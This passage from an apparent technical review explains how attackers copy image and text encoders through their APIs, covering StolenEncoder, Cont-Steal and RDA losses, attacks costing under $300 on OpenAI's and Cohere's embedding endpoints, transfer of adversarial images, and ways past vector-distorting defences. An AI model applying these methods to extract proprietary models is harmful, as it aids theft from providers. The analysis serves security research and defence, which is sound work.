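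Wu and colleagues reran StolenEncoder with 2,500 images and a target trained on CIFAR10. The accuracy ratio was 99% on MNIST and 96% on Fashion-MNIST, but 79% on CIFAR10 and 69% on CIFAR100. In a smaller experiment on finer distinctions, the ratio was 45% for 200 bird species and 40% for 101 kinds of food. Querying the target with 25,000 images instead of 2,500 helped only moderately, raising the copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 71.98% to 76.23%. The target's accuracy was about 91%.

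The rerun by Wu and colleagues also gave only 64% on GTSRB, where Liu and colleagues had found 98%. Wu and colleagues were using StolenEncoder as a baseline and may not have tuned it as carefully as Liu and colleagues did. They also used a smaller copy, a ResNet18, and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings. The classifier in the original experiments had two hidden layers and learned from 39,209 labelled traffic signs, so it could make up for some of what a weaker encoder missed. Shorter classifier training is a less likely cause. When Liu and colleagues cut it from 500 epochs to 100, the number used in the rerun, both accuracies fell by at least 15 points, but the ratio stayed at 95%.

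Sha and colleagues measured agreement, which Liu and colleagues had not, when they compared StolenEncoder with their own attack. The target was trained on CIFAR10, and the test images also came from CIFAR10. When the attacker queried with CIFAR10 images too, the classifiers on the copy and on the target predicted the same class for 81.1% of the test images with StolenEncoder and 78.5% with plain matching. With STL10 images as queries, agreement was 76.6% for StolenEncoder and 49.9% for plain matching. The augmentations therefore helped more when the attacker's images differed from the target's, though the classifiers still disagreed on almost a quarter of the test images.

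## Contrastive stealing and averaged targets

StolenEncoder trains the copy to match one stored vector at a time. Its loss does not measure how the vectors for different images compare, although customers use embeddings mainly for such comparisons. Sha and colleagues added these comparisons in Cont-Steal, which uses the contrastive loss that developers use to pretrain encoders and takes one half of each matching pair from the target. In a later attack, RDA, Wu and colleagues kept most of this idea but cut the number of queries by averaging the target's vectors for each image before training starts.

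### The loss in Cont-Steal

In each epoch, the attacker makes two random augmentations of every image, sends one to the target's endpoint and feeds the other to the copy. Training pulls the copy's vector toward the target's vector for the same image and pushes it away from the vectors of all other images in the batch. Those other vectors, called negatives, come from both the target and the copy.

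Write *t*ᵢ for the target's vector for image *i* and *s*ᵢ for the copy's. In a batch of *N* images, the loss for image *i* is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(s_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(s_i,t_k)/\tau)+\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\cos(s_i,s_k)/\tau)}$$

The first sum in the denominator includes the matching pair itself. The attacker averages this loss over the batch.

In a batch of two images, a dog and a ship, with τ at 0.5, the copy's vector for the dog might have a similarity of 0.8 to the target's vector for the dog, 0.2 to the target's vector for the ship and 0.6 to the copy's own vector for the ship. The three exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 3.32, so the loss for the dog is −log(4.95/9.77), or 0.68. Much of this loss comes from the similarity between the copy's own vectors for the dog and the ship. If training lowers that similarity from 0.6 to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.47. With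 negatives from the target alone, the initial loss would have been only 0.26, and training would have done less to separate the copy's vectors for the two images. Sha and colleagues used batches of 128, which gives each image 127 negatives from each encoder.

Plain matching reaches its lowest possible loss when the copy returns exactly the target's vectors, but Cont-Steal's loss can fall further when the copy's vectors differ from the target's. For example, if a batch contains two dogs whose target vectors have a similarity of 0.9, a copy that returned the same two vectors would have a loss of 0.97. The loss falls to 0.60 if the copy moves the dogs' vectors apart, so that each has a similarity of 0.9 to the right target vector, 0.62 to the wrong one and 0.22 to the copy's other vector. The attacker is therefore training an encoder that spreads images out more than the target does. This may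 help a classifier tell them apart, but it could also make the copy less faithful.

### How well the copies work

In the main example, the target was a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10. The attacker queried it with STL10 images, and STL10 was also the downstream task. The copy reached 71.4% accuracy with Cont-Steal and 45.7% with plain matching. Sha and colleagues report 73.4% for a target of this kind in a separate test, so the Cont-Steal copy was about 97% as accurate as such a target.

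Cont-Steal also agreed with the target more often than StolenEncoder did. With CIFAR10 as the task and STL10 images as queries, classifiers built on the copy and the target agreed on 82.9% of test images, compared with 76.6% for StolenEncoder. The gap was smaller with CIFAR10 images as queries, at 84.5% compared with 81.1%. Some of Cont-Steal's advantage may come from extra queries, because it needs a new query for every image in every epoch.

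So the contrastive loss did not make these copies less faithful than the alternatives, but it is harder to say how faithful they were. An ordinary encoder of the target's kind scored 87.1% on CIFAR10, and the copy made with STL10 images scored 82.8%. Two classifiers this accurate would agree on only about 72% of the images if their errors were unrelated. The measured agreement of 82.9% suggests copying, though any two good classifiers will share some mistakes because some images are hard for all of them. Only a comparison with an independently trained encoder could show how much of the agreement comes from the theft.

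Cont-Steal can also outperform plain matching with fewer images and less training. With a tenth of the STL10 images and ten epochs, it reached 56.2% agreement in this test. With all the images and 100 epochs, plain matching reached 47.9% and Cont-Steal reached 81.2%. The copy's architecture mattered little: against an 18-layer ResNet target, agreement ranged from 81.5% for a copy with MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, to 84.4% for a 50-layer ResNet.

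Sha and colleagues then attacked three stronger encoders that anyone can download. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and the third was CLIP's image encoder. Classifiers on the three targets scored about 90% on CIFAR10. Each cell gives the agreement on that task in per cent, first for plain matching and then for Cont-Steal:

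| Images used as queries | ViT | MAE | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 74.5 / 96.7 | 55.5 / 71.2 | 81.5 / 88.9 |
| STL10 | 55.3 / 94.2 | 45.1 / 62.4 | 55.0 / 90.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 58.7 / 94.4 | 41.9 / 54.8 | 57.8 / 89.3 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 60.2 / 69.6 | 39.5 / 50.1 | 46.5 / 59.8 |

Cont-Steal won in all twelve cases, often by more than 30 points. It did worst against MAE, perhaps because MAE's training doesn't push the vectors of different images apart, whereas Cont-Steal's loss does.

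The copy of ViT trained on house numbers from SVHN agreed with its target on 94.4% of CIFAR10 images. This is surprisingly high, because photographs of digits contain little that could teach a new network to recognise animals and vehicles. Wu and colleagues used 2,500 house numbers and a different target, and their copy scored only 63.63% on CIFAR10. Cont-Steal may have had many more images, since SVHN has over 70,000 for training. Another possible explanation is that the copies started from pretrained weights, but Sha and colleagues describe this experiment too briefly for readers to tell whether either explanation is right.

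### Do the copy's own negatives matter?

Sha and colleagues trained copies with and without one of the two groups of negatives. The target was trained with BYOL, another self-supervised method. With STL10 images as queries, agreement was 81.7% with the full loss and 31.4% without that group. In their table, the missing group is labeled as the target's vectors, but in the text it is the copy's. The text is probably right, since the whole passage is about the copy's negatives.

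A drop of 50 points is hard to reconcile with their other results, though, and a difference of two or three points is more believable. When they compared Cont-Steal with rival attacks, InfoNCE, a contrastive loss without negatives from the copy, reached 80.6% agreement with STL10 images, only 2.3 points below Cont-Steal. The two tests used different targets, but that hardly explains such a large discrepancy. Wu and colleagues also found a small effect. Their copies averaged 69.43% accuracy over seven tasks with InfoNCE and 72.23% with a similar loss that adds negatives from the copy.

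More negatives may not always be better, although Sha and colleagues give this as their reason for adding them. When they varied the batch size, agreement was 82.7% with 16 images per batch and 77.5% with 256. However, larger batches also mean fewer weight updates per epoch, which could have hurt the copy too.

### Averaging the target's vectors

The vector for a single view of an image may be unrepresentative, so Wu and colleagues wanted to use the target's vectors for several views. Cont-Steal uses many views but needs a query for each. In their compromise, RDA ("refine, discriminate and align"), the attacker makes about ten random crops and alterations of each image, sends them all to the endpoint and stores the average of the returned vectors. Training then uses these averages and needs no more queries.

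A short calculation shows why the average is a sensible thing to store. Let *t*₁ to *t*ₙ be the target's vectors for *n* crops of one image, *p* their average and *s* the copy's vector. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\lVert s-t_c\rVert^2 = \lVert s-p\rVert^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\lVert t_c-p\rVert^2$$

The last term does not depend on the copy, so if the attacker uses squared distance, training on the average updates the copy in exactly the same direction as training on all *n* vectors at once. But averaging removes the differences between crops, so the copy cannot learn how the target responds to each one.

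Averaging also shortens vectors. If the target returns (0.6, 0.8) for one crop and (1, 0) for another, both vectors have length 1, but their average is (0.8, 0.4), which has length 0.89. The more the vectors for the crops differ, the shorter their average is.

RDA's loss has two parts. The discriminating part resembles Cont-Steal's loss, with the stored averages in place of fresh vectors from the target. By default the attacker feeds five new crops of each image to the copy in every epoch. The aligning part pulls the copy's vectors towards the right average in both length and direction:

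$$L_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{D_i}{C_i}$$

Here *D*ᵢ is the mean squared distance between the average for image *i* and the copy's vectors for its crops, and *C*ᵢ is their mean cosine similarity, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The logarithm makes the same change in distance affect the loss more as the copy improves. A rise in *D*ᵢ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.12 to the loss, but one from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.29. When Wu and colleagues removed the logarithms, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.9 points on the four tasks they tested.

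Using 2,500 images to steal an encoder trained on CIFAR10, RDA reached an accuracy ratio of 86% on CIFAR10 and 83% on CIFAR100. Cont-Steal reached 80% and 74%, despite making ten times as many queries. RDA and Cont-Steal were close on the two harder datasets where StolenEncoder had done badly. On the dataset of 101 kinds of food, both reached about 80%, twice StolenEncoder's 40%. On the dataset of 200 bird species, they reached 57% and 55%, against 45% for StolenEncoder.

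Averaging accounts for less than half of RDA's advantage over StolenEncoder. On CIFAR10, StolenEncoder's ratio was 79%, while RDA's was 84% when Wu and colleagues queried each image only once, in its original form, and 86% with ten crops. On CIFAR100, the corresponding figures were 69%, 77% and 83%. The rest of the gain must come from the loss and the extra crops during training.

Wu and colleagues also attacked Google's ImageNet encoder and CLIP, two of the targets in the StolenEncoder experiments. They used 40,000 images for the ImageNet encoder and 60,000 for CLIP, and trained an 18-layer copy of each 50-layer target. Across four tasks, the accuracy ratio ranged from 94% to 99% for the ImageNet encoder and from 81% to 97% for CLIP. The ratio for StolenEncoder's copy of CLIP was at least 93%, but that attack used nearly twice as many images, a larger copy and a more powerful classifier.

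CLIP also required a change to the loss. Its image vectors cluster more tightly than those of the ImageNet encoder, probably because they share a space with the vectors for captions. The discriminating part of the loss spreads vectors out, so it would make the copy's vectors less clustered than CLIP's. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the aligning part 20 times its usual weight. An attacker could make the same adjustment, since they can see the clustering in the vectors the endpoint returns.

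To avoid legal trouble, the attack was tested on two encoders downloaded from public collections rather than on commercial endpoints. The attacker was assumed to know only the length of the encoders' vectors. The stolen encoders' accuracy was 85% and nearly 100% of the originals' on CIFAR10, and 108% and 91% on CIFAR100.

### An ImageNet encoder and up to 250,000 queries

The attacks by Dziedzic and colleagues in 2022 show what happens as the number of queries grows. Their target was a public encoder with 50 layers, trained on ImageNet, which returns 2,048 numbers per image. They queried it with ImageNet's own training images and compared two losses. One was the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between matching numbers in the two vectors. The other was InfoNCE. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

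| Encoder | Queries | CIFAR100 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | | 71.5 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 91.9 |
| Copy, MSE | 50,000 | 17.2 | 49.5 | 39.7 | 84.7 |
| Copy, MSE | 100,000 | 23.0 | 27.1 | 27.3 | 82.1 |
| Copy, MSE | 200,000 | 22.6 | 47.8 | 55.4 | 87.6 |
| Copy, InfoNCE | 50,000 | 35.1 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 88.5 |
| Copy, InfoNCE | 100,000 | 38.9 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 89.0 |
| Copy, InfoNCE | 200,000 | 53.4 | 81.2 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
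| Copy, InfoNCE | 250,000 | 57.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.2 |

The best copy comes within two points of the target on Fashion-MNIST but trails it by 14.5 points on CIFAR100. With five times as many queries, InfoNCE's score rose by less than two points on Fashion-MNIST and by 22 points on CIFAR100. With MSE, the CIFAR100 score stopped improving after 100,000 queries.

The results fluctuate widely. InfoNCE's score on SVHN fell from 61.5% to 48.3% when the number of queries doubled, then rose to 71.5% with 25% more. MSE's score on STL10 dropped by 22 points and then recovered. More data should not make a copy so much worse, so a ten-point difference in a single result may mean little. InfoNCE's lead on CIFAR100 is more reliable because it is at least 15 points at all three query counts tested with both losses.

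MSE did better when the queries resembled the downstream task. With 50,000 CIFAR10 images as queries, it scored 75.7% on CIFAR10, compared with 61.8% for InfoNCE. It also led by 43.9% to 32.9% on CIFAR100, which contains similar small photographs. But on Fashion-MNIST, InfoNCE led by 82.1% to 61.7%, and its lead on STL10 was even wider. Training with MSE seems to reproduce the target's vectors well for images like the queries, while the copy trained with InfoNCE works better on other kinds of images.

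Dziedzic and colleagues also tested whether the attacker gains anything by reconstructing the discarded projection head, where a contrastive loss might work better. Against a smaller target trained on CIFAR10, training directly on the returned vectors gave 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR10. Reconstructing the head first gave 59.9%, and using the real head gave 75.6%. On SVHN, the real head improved accuracy by 2.5 points, but the reconstructed head didn't help.

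### Why the experiments disagree about the best loss

The published comparisons of loss functions seem to contradict each other. Liu and colleagues ran StolenEncoder with three distances as the loss and tested the copied encoders on traffic signs. Straight-line (L2) distance gave 79.43% accuracy, the sum of absolute differences 74.52% and cosine distance 61.07%. They say cosine distance scored low because it ignores the vectors' lengths.

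Wu and colleagues found that cosine similarity was much better than squared distance. Their target was again a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Loss | CIFAR10 | Traffic signs | House numbers | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 65.66 | 32.79 | 62.97 | 61.00 |
| InfoNCE | 73.99 | 58.82 | 68.88 | 69.43 |
| Softmax distillation | 77.35 | 57.04 | 69.38 | 70.58 |
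| RDA, discriminating part only | 75.54 | 65.77 | 71.15 | 72.23 |
| Cosine similarity | 80.23 | 55.53 | 75.94 | 72.54 |
| RDA, aligning part only | 79.70 | 55.96 | 76.70 | 72.55 |
| RDA, both parts | 79.39 | 62.75 | 73.74 | 73.28 |

Part of the conflict may come from terminology. L2 and MSE both use the straight-line distance between two vectors, but MSE squares it. With MSE, an image whose vector is off by 4 therefore produces a gradient at the copy's output four times as large as one whose vector is off by 1, while with the unsquared distance the two gradients are equally large. A few images that the copy fits badly can therefore dominate training with MSE. StolenEncoder's choice of L2 doesn't show that MSE would have beaten cosine distance there.

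StolenEncoder and RDA also store different vectors. StolenEncoder stores the target's vector for the original image, so its length is one the target produces. RDA stores the average of the vectors for ten crops, which is shorter by an amount that depends on how much the crops differ. A loss that includes length makes the copy reproduce this shortening, while cosine similarity ignores it. RDA's aligning part also includes length, and did no better than cosine similarity on its own.

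One comparison from the same laboratory is consistent with both explanations. Wu and colleagues reran StolenEncoder on the same target with one unaveraged vector per image, and the copy scored 71.98% on CIFAR10, six points more than MSE achieved with averages of ten crops.

The downstream classifiers could also matter, because Wu and colleagues used simpler ones than Liu and colleagues and trained them for fewer epochs. A copy trained only on cosine similarity can return vectors of any length, and a classifier with a fixed learning rate learns more slowly from short ones. Short vectors might have made the cosine copy perform worse in the StolenEncoder experiment. But the shorter classifier training used for RDA should have increased this effect, unless those copies returned longer vectors. Separating these causes would require training copies with each loss on both kinds of stored vector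 and testing them with the same classifier.

The results for distillation with a softmax differ even more. A softmax turns the embedding into a set of probabilities by taking the exponential of each number and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The attacker then trains the copy to reproduce those probabilities, as if the encoder were a classifier. Liu and colleagues got 9.54% accuracy on traffic signs with this method. Sha and colleagues found agreement of only 21.3% on CIFAR10, even with CIFAR10 images as queries. But in the table above, the same kind of loss beats InfoNCE on average and comes within three points of the full RDA loss.

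Liu and colleagues explain their result by saying that the loss suits classifiers and not encoders. That cannot be the whole explanation if the loss worked for RDA. The scale of the numbers is a likely cause. If an embedding has 512 numbers, half of them 0 and half 0.1, a softmax with a temperature of 1, the value Liu and colleagues used, gives every number a probability close to 1/512. A perfect copy would have a loss of 6.237, and a useless copy that returned 512 equal numbers for every image would have a loss of 6.238. That difference is too small to be much use in training. If the attacker first divides the numbers by a temperature of 0.01, the larger ones become 10 and the difference in loss is much bigger. If the numbers start out large, a few of them get almost all the probability and the rest barely affect the loss. Whether softmax distillation works may therefore depend on the temperature,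 a setting that the other losses don't need.

The choice between matching and a contrastive loss also depends on the number of queries. Dziedzic and colleagues attacked their smaller target with photographs of house numbers and measured accuracy on CIFAR10. With 5,000 queries, MSE reached 55.6% and InfoNCE 50.5%. The two were level at 10,000 queries, and at 50,000 InfoNCE reached 71.8% and MSE 61.6%. RDA gets good results with a partly contrastive loss and only 2,500 images, but its attacker also uses several crops of each image in every epoch.

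The same trade-off between the attacker's own images and unfamiliar ones may explain the RDA table, where the discriminating part is best on traffic signs and the aligning part is best on house numbers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the aligning part fits the copy more closely to the attacker's images, and that house numbers resemble these images more than traffic signs do, but they did not measure the resemblance. An attacker who wants a general-purpose copy should probably use both parts, though the average gain over plain cosine similarity is only 0.7 points, which matters much less than avoiding MSE.

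### Adversarial images made on the copy

An adversarial image is an image altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The standard methods for making one need the gradient, which measures how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, which an API customer doesn't have. A customer with a copy of the network can use the copy to make the image, then try it on the target.

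Sha and colleagues tested this on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, with a classifier for STL10 on top. They used three methods. FGSM changes all the pixels in a single step, while BIM and PGD take many smaller steps. As a control, they made adversarial images on an unrelated network trained on house numbers. The figures are accuracies in per cent, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack:

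| Method | Copy, images made on the copy | Target, images made on the copy | Target, images made on the unrelated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.7 | 13.1 | 19.4 |
| BIM | 5.4 | 19.2 | 23.5 |
| PGD | 9.2 | 20.3 | 24.6 |

The images made on the copy lowered the target's score more than the unrelated network's images every time, but only by four to six points. A target of this kind scores about 73% without any attack. With PGD, the unrelated network's images lower that score by about 49 points and the copy's images lower it by four more, so most of the damage did not require theft.

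The unrelated network is also a weak control. An attacker with STL10 images could have trained an encoder on them without querying the target, and that encoder might have produced more harmful images than a network trained on house numbers. The experiment lacks a test with random changes of the same strength, which would show how much of the damage comes from disturbing the images at all. The results are consistent with a copy that helps a little, but they only weakly support the idea that stealing an encoder makes it much easier to fool.

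Learning even one fact about the target may help an attacker. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models, which take both images and text. Using only the model's responses, the attacker works out the size of the patches into which the model divides an image. Adversarial images tailored to that size transfer to the model more effectively. The attack does not produce a copy of the encoder.

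### Attacks since 2025

Two more recent attacks target image encoders whose APIs have defences. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends existing attacks with a step that repairs vectors the provider has deliberately distorted. *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (Xie and Wu, 2026) reports a way past B4B, a defence that distorts vectors more as a customer's queries cover more of the embedding space. The copies lost little quality.

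## Copying text encoders, including commercial ones

All the commercial encoders described at the start accept text, and several accept only text. StolenEncoder starts the copy from random weights, but someone copying a text encoder can start from a public language model such as BERT, which already captures a good deal about words and sentences. The attacker then adjusts that model until its vectors match the target's.

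### Sentence encoders of known design

In *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) attacked encoders built from three public language models: TinyBERT, BERT base and RoBERTa large. Each had been further trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the best case, the attack needed only one query for every 40 examples in the target's training data.

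That ratio excludes the pretraining behind both models. The target and the copy each started from a public language model, so the stolen vectors probably had to convey only what the target had learned since then.

The attacker also knew more about the target than an OpenAI customer knows about OpenAI's encoders, though later papers disagree about how much. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2024) says the attack assumed full knowledge of the target's architecture and training data. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes a weaker assumption, in which the endpoint may reveal the type of architecture and possibly the pretraining data. In that version, the attacker trains a public model with the same architecture, or at least the same vector length, on sentence pairs from any open source.

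The copies were tested on SentEval, a 2018 collection of tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Tamber and colleagues consider SentEval too simple, and it does not cover search, the main use of commercial encoders. A copy's errors probably reduce its performance more on search than on classification. In the compression experiments by Kisako and colleagues, search performance fell much more than classification performance.

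### Two live commercial encoders

Tamber and colleagues attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, then the two companies' flagship encoders. They did not know how either company had built or trained its encoder. OpenAI's encoder accepts up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) and returns embeddings of 3,072 numbers, while Cohere's accepts up to 512 tokens and returns embeddings of 1,024 numbers. The two performed about equally well at search, with published average nDCG@10 scores of 55.4 and 55.0 on a standard benchmark.

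Tamber and colleagues built their copies from BERT base, which has 110 million weights, and BERT large, which has 340 million. The training texts came from MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million short web passages and 809,000 Bing search queries. After removing near-duplicates and setting some texts aside for validation, they had 8.7 million texts, more than nine tenths of them passages. They collected the target's vector for each text and trained the copies on these pairs. MS MARCO also contains human judgments of which passage answers which query, but the attack does not need them.

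Customers using Cohere's endpoint specify whether a text is a search query or a document, and the endpoint presumably treats the two differently. The copies therefore received each text with the word "Query" or "Document" in front of it. OpenAI's endpoint does not make this distinction.

The whole attack cost less than $300 per target. Tamber and colleagues list the usual motives of saving money and keeping texts private, and add one specific to search, which they did not test. Someone who wants a web page to rank higher could use the copy to find wording that scores well, then publish it in the hope that the original ranks it highly too.

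### The loss and the bridge between vector lengths

With *t*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ again standing for the target's and the copy's vectors, the loss for *n* texts is the average cosine similarity with its sign reversed:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(t_i,s_i)$$

It reaches its minimum of −1 when every pair of vectors points the same way. Both endpoints return vectors of length 1, and Tamber and colleagues scaled the copy's vectors to length 1 as well. Then

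$$\lVert t_i-s_i\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(t_i,s_i)$$

so minimising this loss is the same as minimising the squared distance. The choice between the two, which mattered so much in the image experiments with RDA, makes no difference here.

The loss requires *t*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ to have the same number of entries, but BERT base produces 768 numbers and OpenAI's encoder 3,072. Tamber and colleagues bridged the gap with a linear layer. BERT computes one vector for each token. The copy averages these into a single vector *h* and multiplies it by a matrix *W* that it learns during training:

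$$s = Wh$$

For OpenAI's encoder and BERT base, *W* has 3,072 rows and 768 columns. These about 2.4 million weights make the copy only 2% larger.

The bridge maps every *h* to a vector *Wh* in the same 768-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional space, so the copy cannot reproduce any part of a target vector outside that subspace. This may matter little, because the numbers in an embedding are highly redundant.

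After training, the attacker can discard the bridge and search with *h*, with no measurable loss in search quality compared with the copy's full-length vectors, even though *W* can change the angles between vectors by stretching some directions more than others. On six test collections, BERT-base copies of OpenAI's encoder averaged 53.3 with the full 3,072 numbers and 53.8 with the 768 numbers before the bridge. For Cohere's encoder, the averages were 55.4 and 55.3. The 768-number vectors are a quarter as long as OpenAI's, so they take less storage and less computation to compare.

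Developers who shrink their own encoders often avoid the bridge another way. *Granite Embedding Models* (2025) describes training a small encoder to reproduce the larger one's similarity scores between texts instead of its vectors, so the two models' vectors can have different lengths. However, rotating all the vectors together leaves every similarity score unchanged, so a copy trained on scores alone can put its vectors in quite different places from the target's. The copy's vectors then can't be compared with the target's.

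### How well the copies search

Tamber and colleagues tested the copies on 17 collections from BEIR, a benchmark whose topics range from biomedicine to finance and fact-checking. They tried every division of labour between the copy and the original. The figures are average nDCG@10:

| Encoding of the texts | Cohere, BERT-base copy | Cohere, BERT-large copy | OpenAI, BERT-base copy | OpenAI, BERT-large copy |
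|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encodes everything | 52.8 | 52.8 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Copy encodes search queries only | 51.5 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Copy encodes documents only | 46.2 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 49.7 |
| Copy encodes everything | 45.9 | 47.1 | 43.5 | 46.7 |

Used alone, each BERT-large copy kept 89% of its target's score, but the losses varied by task. The copy of Cohere's encoder almost matched the original on newspaper articles (53.9 against 54.1 on the Robust04 collection) but fell from 89.0 to 70.7 on FEVER, which involves finding evidence for or against a factual claim. The copy of OpenAI's encoder scored within a point of the original on finding duplicate questions but lost almost 15 points on questions about finance.

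The copies did better on new questions about the MS MARCO passages. The BERT-large copy of Cohere's encoder scored 71.8, compared with 71.1 for the original, and the copy of OpenAI's scored 68.8, compared with 71.7. These tests have only about 50 questions each, so the copy of Cohere's encoder is best treated as equal to the original.

The copies' BEIR scores are more impressive than they look because the training texts all came from MS MARCO. According to Tamber and colleagues, earlier encoders fine-tuned on MS MARCO did well on its own passages but worse on BEIR than BM25, a formula that mostly counts matching words. The copies seem to have learned some ability to search other kinds of text from the target's vectors.

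The experiment doesn't include the natural baseline for the copies, a BERT encoder trained on the same texts without the stolen vectors. Tamber and colleagues do cite one outside comparison, Arctic-Embed, which Snowflake trained from BERT base and released for anyone to download. It averages 55.1 on a benchmark where the two commercial encoders score 55.4 and 55.0. The copies trail the originals by almost six points on the 17 BEIR collections, which overlap with that benchmark but aren't identical to it. Someone who only wanted a good small encoder in 2024 would have done better to download Arctic-Embed, while stealing made more sense for someone who wanted vectors that matched OpenAI's or Cohere's.

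### Using the copy and the original together

If a copy's vectors match the original encoder's, a company that has already paid to embed its documents can keep those stored vectors and run the copy locally for search queries only. It then pays nothing per search, does not wait for a remote server, and does not show its users' searches to the provider. With Cohere's encoder, this arrangement scored 51.9, less than a point below the original.

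The mixed arrangements do better because fewer errors enter each comparison. Let *q* and *d* be the original's vectors for a search query and a document, and let *e* and *f* be the copy's errors on them. If the copy encodes both texts, the similarity becomes

$$(q+e)\cdot(d+f) = q\cdot d + e\cdot d + q\cdot f + e\cdot f$$

If the copy encodes only the search query, *f* is zero and the last two terms disappear. Two errors that are harmless separately can together change the ranking. Suppose the original encoder puts the relevant document 20 degrees to one side of the search query and an irrelevant one 26 degrees to the other side. If the copy turns the query 2 degrees away from the relevant document, the angles become 22 and 24 degrees, and the relevant document still ranks first. If the copy also moves the relevant document 2 degrees further from the query and the irrelevant one 2 degrees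 closer, the angles become 24 and 22 degrees, and the irrelevant document ranks first.

It is less clear whether the copy should encode the search queries or the documents. An error in the query's embedding affects every document's score through the same vector *e*, while each document's embedding has its own error, so one might expect document errors to scramble the ranking more. Cohere's results fit this expectation. On Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia passages, the copy scored 61.9 when it encoded the queries and 50.6 when it encoded the documents. OpenAI's encoder showed the opposite pattern. On a collection of papers about COVID-19, the copy scored 59.9 when it encoded the queries and 76.5 when it encoded the documents. The copies were trained on eleven times as many passages as search queries, which could explain OpenAI's pattern but not Cohere's.

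For an OpenAI customer, it was therefore better to encode the documents with the copy and keep paying for searches. This saves money on a large collection but gives up the privacy.

The mixed scores are also evidence of the copy's faithfulness, which the tests on image encoders often failed to measure. A good encoder trained independently would be useless here, because its vectors would have no meaningful relation to the stored ones. The copy can score 51.9 only if it puts search queries close to where Cohere's encoder would put them.

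Developers also build such pairs deliberately. Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025), in *LEAF*, trained small encoders to be compatible with a larger one, so that the large one can encode documents and the small one search queries. Their search encoder, with 23 million weights, ranked first among models of its size on BEIR's public leaderboard, and it scored higher when paired with the larger encoder. The method needs only the larger encoder's outputs, so it would also work through an API. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) handles differing vector lengths by cutting the large encoder's vectors down to the small encoder's length. It first trains the small encoder to match the large one, then adjusts both together. A thief could do the first step but not the second, which requires the large encoder's weights.

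### More data, other losses and two targets at once

A small fraction of the data was enough for a fairly good copy of Cohere's encoder. Tamber and colleagues trained BERT-base copies on three amounts of data and tested them on the questions about MS MARCO passages:

| Target | 100,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs | 8.7 million pairs | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 67.5 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
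| OpenAI | 59.4 | 64.9 | 68.6 | 71.7 |

With 100,000 pairs, the copy of Cohere's encoder reached 95% of the original's score, and the copy of OpenAI's reached 83%. Increasing the number of pairs to 8.7 million also raised the Cohere copy's scores by 1.6 to 5.6 points on four BEIR collections covering other subjects.

Tamber and colleagues also tried Cont-Steal's contrastive loss, which had clearly beaten plain matching on images. They used BERT base and 100,000 pairs from Cohere, and averaged the scores over six collections. The cosine loss scored 52.1, while the contrastive loss scored 47.1 with a temperature τ of 0.05 and only 21.2 with τ at 0.01. Sha and colleagues had not stated which temperature they used.

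The score at τ = 0.01 is probably very low because the loss became small too early in training. A contrastive loss falls as the copy's vector becomes more similar to the right target vector than to the wrong ones, and at a low temperature a slight lead brings it close to zero. The batches held 256 texts, which gives each text 510 negatives. Suppose the copy's vector has a similarity of 0.5 to the right target vector and 0.4 to every negative. With τ at 0.01, the loss is already only 0.02, so the copy learns little more, although it is still far from matching the target. With τ at 0.05, the loss is 4.25 and training continues.

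A higher temperature might have closed more of the remaining five-point gap, but only two values were tested. Tamber and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss may do harm when texts in a batch are similar, because it pushes their vectors apart even if the target puts them close together. Spreading the vectors out too much may also do more harm in search, which compares them directly, than in the image tests, where a newly trained classifier could compensate.

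When Wu and colleagues compared losses on images, cosine similarity beat InfoNCE on average, so the image results also support the contrastive loss less than Cont-Steal's wins suggest. The image and text results are therefore fairly consistent in favouring the cosine loss as a starting point, and it has no temperature to tune.

One copy can also learn from two targets. Tamber and colleagues joined Cohere's and OpenAI's vectors end to end, making 4,096 numbers per text. Since both parts have length 1, the cosine similarity of two joined vectors is simply the average of the two encoders' similarities, so searching with them amounts to letting both encoders vote. The averages over six collections were:

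| Source of the vectors | Original | BERT-large copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 59.1 | 56.7 |
| OpenAI | 60.2 | 55.0 |
| Both, joined | 62.6 | 57.7 |

The copy of both encoders scored higher than each single copy but lower than either original on average. It outscored at least one original on four of the six collections and both on only one, though Tamber and colleagues write that it often scored higher than either original alone. *Jasper and Stella* (2024) applies the same idea openly, training a small encoder on the outputs of several large ones with a cosine loss and two other losses based on comparisons between texts.

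### Did a shared starting point make Cohere's encoder easier to copy?

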